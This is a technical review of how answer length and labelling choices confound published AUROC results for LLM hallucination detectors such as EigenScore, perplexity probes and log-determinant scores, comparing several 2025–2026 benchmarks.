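|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Flag | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flag, length regressed out | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Flag, length regressed out, real trend added back | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Best combination of flag and length | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The flag has a lower AUROC than token count (first two rows of the middle column), but it still scores 0.70 among answers of equal length, where token count has no value. The two combined reach 0.86. A detector can therefore be useful even if it scores below the length baseline, and most of a detector's AUROC can come from length even if it scores above the baseline.

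Matching right and wrong answers by length gives the same 0.50 and 0.70 as the length bands. It keeps 20 right and 20 wrong answers of each length, so it discards 120 of the 200. Half the remaining answers of each length are wrong, which isn't true of the model's full set of answers.

Regressing out length lowers AUROC here from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the flag does not depend directly on length. Long answers are more often wrong, so 62% of them get a flag, compared with 38% of short ones. The regression treats that difference as an effect of length and subtracts it, so a flag counts for less on a long answer than on a short one. Estimating the slope separately for right and wrong answers would avoid this, since the slope is zero in both groups, but that requires correctness labels.

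### The regression in UNCERTAINTY-LINE

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, turned the regression into a general correction for detectors. For an answer of length L with score u, they fit

u = a + bL + r

by least squares on a set of answers and use the residual r as the new score. This step needs no labels. They use it for translation, where the length of the output depends mostly on the length of the source text and quality hardly changes with length.

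For tasks where quality does change with length, the method fits a second line, q = c + dL, to the measured quality of labelled answers. The corrected score is then r − (c + dL), which restores the real trend. In the fourth row of the table above, this raises AUROC to 0.83, well above the flag's own 0.70, because the added term is itself a detector based on length. The formula also subtracts a quality from an uncertainty, so the result depends on their scales, which the paper's description of the method doesn't specify. And if the quality labels come from ROUGE-L, fitting the second line builds their bias into the detector.

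The tests used eight sets of translations into English, one set of news summaries (XSum) and one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B did all the tasks, and EuroLLM 9B did only the translations. Vashurin and colleagues measured success by the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most doubtful are rejected first. The ratio is 0 if this works no better than rejecting at random and 1 if it works as well as a perfect ranking.

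The slopes in the table are for Llama's translations from Czech, and the other columns give the average change in the ratio after the correction. COMET is a neural measure of translation quality.

| Detector | Slope with length | Translation (COMET) | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.467 | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Naive entropy | 0.449 | +0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
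| Perplexity | −0.070 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.083 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Length-normalized entropy | −0.004 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.046 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The translation results are the most convincing, because the correction used there needs no labels and adds no length signal. With Llama and COMET, the best corrected detector beat the best uncorrected one on all eight test sets, by as much as 0.14 (from 0.45 to 0.59 on one of the two Russian sets). The paper's main table also gives results for two other quality measures, but the two sets of results are identical in every cell, so one is probably a copying error.

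The gains on mathematics are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as answers got longer, but so did perplexity and mean token entropy, so both detectors scored longer answers as more reliable when they were less often correct. The correction removed that trend and added the opposite one. Sequence probability already scored longer answers as less reliable, and it gained nothing from the correction. Part of perplexity's 0.09 gain therefore comes from answer length alone, and the comparison has no length-only baseline to show how much.

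Fitting a straight line also leaves any curved dependence on length in the residuals. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider a line a reasonable first correction, but it could work poorly for the single-pass log-determinant score. For the artificial hidden states used earlier, where every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5, this score depends only on length and falls steeply over the first few tokens. The next table shows a line fitted to the score at five lengths.

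| Tokens | Mean log-determinant | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.14 | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.45 | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| 50 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| 100 | −0.65 | −0.71 | +0.06 |

The residuals have no linear correlation with length, but length still determines them entirely. An answer of two tokens gets a corrected score 0.28 higher than one of ten tokens. Using the logarithm of length in the regression would reduce the problem for this score, and comparing answers within bands of similar length would avoid it without assuming how the score varies with length.

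### RAGTruth in five length bands

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 45 scores on RAGTruth, using 1,959 human-labeled answers from each of three models. Llama-2-13B's hallucination rate rises from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.85 in the longest fifth. Longer answers have more room for errors, which could by itself explain the rise. If every token had the same small chance of starting an error, answers in the longest fifth would need to be about six times as long as those in the shortest to produce this rise.

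Over all answers, length is hard to beat.

| Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Attention Score, summed | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| EigenScore | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

These AUROCs keep each detector's direction fixed, so they can fall below 0.5, unlike those in *The Illusion of Progress*. On Mistral, EigenScore tended to be lower for hallucinated answers than for the others. Reversing its direction would give an AUROC of only 0.68, slightly below that of answer length.

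Answer length performs close to chance within each length band (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57), so most of its predictive value comes from comparing short answers with long ones. Sequence probability keeps an AUROC of 0.64 or more in every band on Mistral, but falls to around chance or below on both Llama models. Its overall AUROC of 0.63 on Llama-2-13B therefore came mostly from length, as expected for a score that adds up a term for every token.

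RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. If one of these tasks produces both longer answers and more errors, length predicts errors partly because it is related to the task, and grouping answers into length bands removes some of the task's effect as well. Answers within a band still vary somewhat in length, as the paper notes.

Controlling for answer length requires answers that differ in length. In the paper's set of long Wikipedia-style answers, nearly all of Llama-2-13B's answers (99.45%) reached the 256-token limit, so their lengths were almost the same. Length's AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 on this set therefore doesn't show that length is uninformative in long answers.

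### Right and wrong answers of equal length

In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) matched answers on length in a test of retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from passages found by a search. They used questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD and four models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote faithful answers from the passages, as well as answers with one change, such as a different name, date or number, that an LLM judge confirmed was unsupported. Ansari and Agrahari then matched the two kinds of answer within bins of similar word count, which left 746 to 2,208 answers for each model and dataset.

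After matching, length alone has an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530 in the eight combinations, so length contributes almost nothing to a detector's score on these sets. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

These figures are weak evidence about errors that a model makes unprompted. Changing one date in a text that follows the passage closely inserts a word that the passage makes improbable, and perplexity measures how improbable the words are. When Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only one passage and labelled the errors that arose naturally, perplexity's score fell to 0.285 for Gemma on HotpotQA and 0.200 for Qwen on SQuAD. The models were filling gaps from memory with text to which they assigned high probability. With two passages, both scores were back above 0.75.

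On 875 human-annotated RAGTruth answers to questions, perplexity's detection score averaged 0.584. The drop from 0.81 or more can't be attributed to the lack of length matching, because the kind of error, the source of the labels and the models that wrote the answers also changed.

### Detectors with little connection to length

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report some of the highest AUROCs in this field, along with two length controls. They trained logistic-regression probes on hidden states from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three models. INSIDE is their version of EigenScore, and LLM-Check is their version of the method in the LLM-Check paper.

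| Dataset | Length alone | INSIDE | LLM-Check | Probe on the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.500 | 0.940 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.961 |
| FaithDial | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.954 |

The probes' AUROC was more than 0.34 higher than that of answer length alone in every case. Removing the effect of length by regression changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003, so they don't appear to be detecting length.

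The labels limit what else we can conclude from these results. The datasets supply pairs of factual and hallucinated texts, and each label records which kind a text is, not whether an answer written by the tested model was correct. HaluEval's two kinds of text also come from different sources, so a probe could learn their differences in style, and controlling for length would not reveal this.

In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.943 on TruthfulQA examples. When they applied the main direction separating factual from hallucinated examples to 817 answers that the model had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477. They conclude that the geometry they describe holds for paired examples but doesn't carry over to generated text.

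The results for the two log-determinant baselines, LLM-Check's Hidden Score and EigenScore, are even weaker evidence about generated answers. An average AUROC of exactly 0.500 across three models, on each of three datasets, suggests that the score barely varied. Lee and colleagues ran every method on the same stored hidden states, taken at the last token of each text. Hidden Score needs the states of all the tokens, and EigenScore needs several sampled answers, so neither method had its normal input. They also regressed length out of the probes but not the baselines.

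When Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, they found at most a weak link between their first-token detector's output and answer length. Controlling for correctness in this way avoids the error that regression produces in the flag example.

Even the uncorrected correlations with answer length are too weak for length alone to explain the detector's results. The strongest was −0.25, for Mistral on TriviaQA. If length predicted errors perfectly there and the detector tracked errors only through length, its AUROC would be about 0.65, assuming roughly normal scores. The actual AUROC was 0.727.

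### Where length is the better signal

Holding answer length constant makes sense only if length is a nuisance variable, and in mathematics it can be the best evidence available. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight models on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem. On one benchmark, output length alone had an AUROC of 0.965.

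Faulty labels are an unlikely cause. A program compared only the final number or the letter of the chosen option with the correct one, so extra words in the solution could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Althoubi cites Santilli and colleagues as the reason for grading this way. The limit of 32,768 tokens could still create an artificial link between length and errors if the test counts solutions that reach it before giving an answer as wrong, since these are among the longest.

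Althoubi argues that the value of length as a signal depends on the format of the answer rather than on reasoning, since length works better on open-ended problems than on multiple-choice questions. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models think for longer when they are stuck. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* attributed the value of length to training in reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. Althoubi tested this with the Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights. On open-ended mathematics, length was no better a signal with reasoning than without it, and the 0.965 came from a model with no reasoning training.

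Lucky guesses probably explain some of that difference. Suppose a model solves half of the questions with short outputs, and makes a long attempt at each of the others before guessing among four options. Length separates the solved questions from the unsolved ones perfectly, but a quarter of the guesses are right, so length predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 1. The observed difference is larger than 0.10.

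Length may also predict errors by identifying hard problems. That would help in deciding which answers to check, but not in choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Consistent with this, Althoubi's study tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple tests. Comparing long and short attempts at the same problem would show whether length predicts the correctness of an individual answer, apart from the problem's difficulty.

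The same rule can't be applied to a new task without checking whether longer answers are more or less accurate there. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to mathematics problems were less accurate, but longer news summaries scored slightly better. Refusals can also reverse the direction. On short factual questions, a refusal is often longer than a right answer. When *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* asked about things that don't exist, refusing was the correct response, and answers that treated those things as real were longer. Length alone reached 0.87 for Llama-2-13B.

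Other signals can also reverse. In Althoubi's tests, a high probability for the final answer was associated, within the same model, with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. A combination of six signals, fitted on one set of mathematics problems, gave no improvement on the other benchmarks.

### Whether the labels or the answers cause the link

Long answers can be labeled "wrong" more often for two reasons. They may actually be wrong more often, or correct answers may be more likely to be mislabeled "wrong" when they are long. Both can happen at once, and an AUROC for length does not separate them.

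The most direct way to separate the effect of faulty labels from a real link between length and correctness is to keep the same answers and change the labels. For Mistral's zero-shot answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length used as a detector scored an average of 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.644 with a judge's labels, where chance is 0.5. The difference of 0.264 is due to the labels. The remaining 0.144 above chance reflects a real link between length and correctness, unless the judge also penalizes length.

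A small human study can check whether the judge is biased by answer length. People mark a random sample of answers as right or wrong. If the judge rejects 5% of the short answers that people accept and 20% of the long ones, it has a length bias, however often it agrees with people overall. The same comparison is needed for the answers that people reject, in case the judge also accepts long wrong answers too often. Tasks with exact answers don't need this check, but results on them don't measure how a judge treats long answers to trivia questions.

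Controlling for length partly removes the bias toward detectors that follow length, even when the labels are poor. If half of the long answers are right, and a labeling rule marks half of those as wrong but makes no other errors, then a third of the long answers marked wrong are mislabeled. Length hardly varies among the long answers, so these mistakes no longer favor detectors that follow length. They act like the independent errors in the formula of Santilli and colleagues, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets a measured AUROC of 0.70. A weaker detector's margin above 0.50 shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

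Holding length constant fails when the labeling rule rejects every long answer, as ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 does beyond five words if the reference has one word. The long band then contains only answers marked wrong, so its AUROC is undefined. Matching drops all the long answers because none marked right is available to pair with those marked wrong. This failure is harder to notice, since length then has an AUROC of 0.5 on the remaining answers and the test appears free of length effects, although it covers only short answers. Regression doesn't correct the labels either. In the earlier example with a rule of this kind, a perfect detector that ignored length still had a measured AUROC of 0.83.

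### What has been done for log-determinant scores

None of these studies uses human or judge labels to test EigenScore or the single-pass log-determinant score with length regressed out or on answers of equal length. The only log-determinant score tested this way is the Attention Score from *LLM-Check*, in the RAGTruth comparison with human labels. That version sums the logarithms instead of averaging them and includes the prompt tokens, so it grows with the length of the whole text. Its correlation with answer length averages 0.61 across the paper's datasets and models.

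On Llama-2-13B, the Attention Score's AUROC ranges from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five length bands and rises as answers get longer. On Mistral there is no such trend. Within the bands of longer Llama answers, length is little help in detecting hallucinations, so something else seems to account for the higher AUROC. The prompt is one possible explanation, because the score also depends on the length of the source text and could help identify the type of task.

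The evidence on EigenScore covers only the first control. On short factual questions, with answers labelled by a judge and refusals excluded, EigenScore scored 0.68, 0.63 and 0.53 on the three models in the same paper, while length scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.59. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so none of these gaps is convincing on its own.

A proper test would have to control the length of the text used to compute the detector's score. EigenScore uses ten sampled answers, while the correctness label belongs to an eleventh, so matching the labelled answers on length would still let the lengths of the samples vary. The length bands should use the mean length of the samples and ideally the spread of their lengths. For the single-pass score, the relevant length is that of the text whose hidden states enter the matrix, including the prompt if the method uses it.

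EigenScore's correlations with length are 0.83 and 0.89, so a linear fit on length leaves 31% and 21% of its variance unexplained. That could still be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. One way to test this is to compute AUROC separately within five length bands. The 3,610 NQ-Open questions that Janiak and colleagues used would give about 720 answers per band, with a standard error of roughly 0.02 for each AUROC. Anyone with the scores, the sample lengths and the judge's labels could run the test without generating new text.

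## A comparison of 22 detectors with a text-only control

Wording, like length, can reveal an answer's label. If a dataset's wrong answers are worded differently from its right ones, a detector can score well by recognizing the wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors and a text-only control on six datasets. They conclude that how researchers built the datasets explains much of the reported progress. This conclusion has some support, but several of the paper's claims conflict with its own tables.

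### Supplied answers and generated answers

Researchers can test an internal-state detector on answers from a dataset or on answers the model writes itself. For the question about *Pride and Prejudice*, a dataset might supply "1813" as the right answer and "1811" as a wrong one. In the first kind of test, called teacher forcing, the model reads the question followed by one of these answers, and the detector scores the resulting hidden states. In the second kind, the model writes its own answer, which then needs a correctness label.

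A supplied wrong answer may contain words that the model would never have chosen. The model's hidden states can then reflect how unexpected the words are, or the writer's style. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong words a high probability. Ansari and Agrahari found a similar difference for perplexity, which detected planted errors far better than some natural ones.

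Supplied answers are also a poor test of detectors that sample new answers from the model. EigenScore and semantic entropy use only those samples, so right and wrong supplied answers to the same question get the same score. If a dataset has one of each for every question, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.5, however well they measure the model's uncertainty.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu class four of their datasets as supplied: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. They class RAGTruth and HaluBench as "live generation", meaning that the model responds freely. That description is doubtful for both:

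- RAGTruth's human labels belong to answers from six older models, which *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* lists. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 detectors, is not among them. It probably read the older models' answers. If it wrote new ones, the human labels don't describe them, and every detector should be near chance.
- For HaluBench, the paper gives a single count of 250 right and 250 wrong answers, although it tests twelve models. Models that wrote their own answers would make different numbers of errors, so these answers probably came with the dataset too.

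Natural answers from other models can still be a useful test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* includes results for ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention to the source passages with a measure of how later layers change the model's predictions. With Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.798 on that model's own RAGTruth answers and 0.727 on answers from all six models. With Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.747 and 0.737.

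### The text control

The control uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more weight. Its score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. As printed, this formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it can't separate the right answer from the wrong one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu presumably compared every answer with the reference and treated low similarity as a sign of hallucination.

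The control's AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that the wrong answers share fewer words with the reference than the right ones do. A detector in use has no reference answer, so this result doesn't show that the answers alone are enough to tell right from wrong. The control is closer to a labelling rule such as ROUGE-L than to a rival detector. An internal-state detector could reach a similar AUROC by detecting which answers are true, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that it must be picking up wording.

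The control also depends on length. If a right answer has n different words of equal weight and the reference is one of them, the cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.29 for twelve. HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, as *The Illusion of Progress* pointed out, so length could account for part of the 0.98.

The control can explain at most about 5% of the variation in AUROC in the published table of 88 results, although a figure in the paper shows 81% for the four supplied datasets. The control has only one value per dataset, so it can't explain differences between detectors on the same dataset, which make up most of the variation.

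*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* provides better evidence that HaluEval's wrong answers are recognizable. It compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on each dataset's labels. Both read the source passage, the question and the answer, but not the reference. The table gives their accuracy.

| Dataset | Origin of the wrong answers | Judge, no training | Trained classifier |
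|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | a model wrote them on request | 0.815 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | natural errors | 0.806 | 0.874 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural errors | 0.749 | 0.727 |

Training helps far more on HaluEval, whose wrong answers were written on request, than on the datasets with natural errors. The small classifier has probably learned what those wrong answers look like, although part of its gain could come from learning what the dataset counts as correct.

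Length can be one of these cues. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of supplied answers to financial questions. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words and the median faithful answer had 25, so every hallucinated answer was longer than at least half of the faithful ones. Length alone would therefore have an AUROC of 0.75 even if it did no better than chance at distinguishing hallucinated answers from the other half of the faithful ones.

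### The fall from 0.96 to 0.62

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduce a probe called DRIFT, which shares its name with a detector from another 2026 paper. Their probe averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four upper layers, takes the differences between layers, and feeds them to a logistic regression. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on new answers that the model generated to HaluEval questions.

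This is the paper's most direct evidence that supplied answers inflate results. But the new answers needed new labels, and the paper doesn't explain who or what assigned them, or how many of those labels were wrong. The new errors may also have been harder to detect for reasons other than wording. A drop of this kind is plausible, since Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they moved from supplied to generated answers.

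The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper reports three different values for DRIFT on the supplied HaluEval answers. The value is 0.96 in the main table, 0.910 in a table of checks, and 0.640 in a table on transfer between datasets, which is barely above the result for new answers. For MedHallu, the same tables give 0.55, 0.890 and 0.401. The paper also claims that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, but it doesn't identify the comparison behind that figure, and the only direct comparison gives 0.34.

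### Internal-state detectors in the main table

The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. HalluShift measures the cosine distance between two layers and needs no training. Activation variance applies a logistic regression to the variation in each coordinate of the hidden state over ten sampled answers. PRISM is a probe on hidden states from a prompt containing a question about truth.

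| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore (listed as INSIDE) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
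| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | none | 0.77 |

SAPLMA and DRIFT both reach 0.91 on HaluBench, and both average 0.879 across twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat this as a signal free of wording effects, and one of their figures shows the text-only control scoring about 0.50 on the two live-generation datasets. But their main table gives the control 0.77 on HaluBench and lists no value for RAGTruth. The probes still beat the control by 0.14, but the control's score shows that HaluBench's wrong answers also differ in wording from the references. DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench and only 0.507 on RAGTruth, so HaluEval and HaluBench may share some cues.

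Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none significantly beats chance. Their table has results for 21 methods, 19 of them in that range. PRISM is below at 0.39, and activation variance is far above at 0.78. With 500 answers, the standard error is about 0.03, so chance can't explain 0.78. The table's summary row omits this result and lists 0.57 as the best.

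The activation-variance result is also relevant to EigenScore, because both methods start from the hidden states of several sampled answers. If 0.78 is correct, the samples contained information about hallucinations that this version of EigenScore did not capture. An error in that figure would be a reason to trust the rest of the table less.

### Why EigenScore may have scored 0.50

In *INSIDE*, EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84. In the comparison, it scored exactly 0.50 on four of six datasets, which suggests a problem with the test. A possible cause is the temperature, which the comparison's reproducibility appendix lists as 0 for all generation. At that temperature, the ten samples for each question would be identical, so EigenScore would hardly vary.

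The main text, however, refers to stochastic samples, and activation variance couldn't reach 0.78 if all ten samples were identical. The sampling settings may have differed between methods.

Supplied answers are another possible cause. If the model sampled from the question alone, EigenScore should have an AUROC of about 0.50 on HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.59, so this explanation is also incomplete. Either way, these figures are weak evidence about how EigenScore performs on a model's own answers.

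Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not control for answer length or include a length baseline. The text-only control can't replace a length baseline, because it mixes length with overlap and requires the reference answer.

### OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* avoids the problem of supplied answers by having four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, write their own answers for 17 datasets. These include trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answers, and with known wrong answers where a dataset has them. It marked each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The test leaves out abstentions, so refusals can't create a link between length and errors. The paper reports no check of these labels against human labels.

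EigenScore is the only one of the 16 methods that uses hidden states without training or fitting. MIND is a trained probe on hidden states, and lexical similarity and semantic entropy use the same five sampled answers as EigenScore. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 17 datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
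| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Perplexity | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SAPLMA | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |

Perplexity beats EigenScore on all four models and needs only one answer. Lexical similarity ties with EigenScore on one model and beats it on the other three, although EigenScore beat lexical similarity in most of EigenScore's original tests. The version of EigenScore used here may be partly responsible, since it uses a different embedding and five samples instead of the original ten.

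Even the weak results may be too high, because *OpenHalDet* uses the test labels to set the direction of each score, so no AUROC in its tables is below 0.5. Under this rule, a useless detector whose AUROC has a standard error of 0.05 would average 0.54. EigenScore's results on RAGTruth, between 0.53 and 0.56, are therefore hard to distinguish from chance.

EigenScore did better on code. It had the highest average of all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.721, and was within 0.001 of the highest on Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.774. This partly agrees with its good results on code in the tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues. But on the two Qwen models it scored only 0.629 and 0.537. One of the two code datasets had only 33 test problems for Llama-3.2-3B, and the labels came from the judge, not from unit tests.

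*OpenHalDet* has no length baseline either. Its printed formula for length-normalized entropy averages the log-probabilities of whole sampled answers without dividing by the number of tokens. If the code follows the formula, the score will tend to rise with the length of the samples, despite the method's name. Length-normalized entropy beats EigenScore on average for all four models, but without a length baseline, the published results don't show how much of that lead comes from length.

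The trained probes need the same check. Still, SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.70 to 0.78 in *OpenHalDet* but 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. ReDeEP also did much better than chance on RAGTruth's human labels. These tests differ in their answers and labels, but together they contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that RAGTruth is an unsolved benchmark for detectors based on activations.

### Seven criteria for a benchmark

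*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, proposes seven criteria for a test of hallucination detectors:

1. The errors arise naturally.
2. People check the test labels.
3. The task involves long source texts.
4. The training labels contain realistic errors.
5. The hallucinations include both claims that contradict the source and claims that it doesn't support.
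6. The answers come from several models.
7. The questions come from several domains.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks in its comparison meets all seven criteria. HaluEval fails the first two. The criteria don't mention answer length, but the first would exclude wrong answers written on request, which often differ in length from the right ones.

The paper's own dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models. Annotators compared each sentence with the source passages and labeled the whole answer a hallucination if any sentence was contradicted or unsupported. As in *LLM-Check*, a longer answer therefore has more chances to be labeled a hallucination. The paper reports results by the length of the source text but not by the length of the answer. It has no length baseline and doesn't test any log-determinant score. ReDeEP, which requires no hallucination labels for training, had an AUROC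 of 0.593 with Llama-2-7B and 0.600 with Llama-2-13B. Between 14% and 22% of the answers needed too much memory to process and got a default score.

A single human annotator was right about 77% of the time, and agreement among three annotators was moderate (kappa 0.46). Labels from a language model favored detectors that resemble the labeller. They raised the measured F1 score of an LLM judge with three sample answers from 0.692 to 0.929, but the trained classifier's only from 0.663 to 0.708.

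TRIVIA+ includes only questions where the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score for word overlap below 0.1 against the reference, a filter meant to find more hallucinations. Annotators judged 18.4% of that model's 1,006 answers to be unfaithful to the source. The other 81.6% would still count as wrong under the 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds common in tests of detectors. Some of them may be refusals, or true statements that don't answer the question, since the annotators accepted both. The 81.6% figure covers only answers selected for low overlap, so it isn't ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers.
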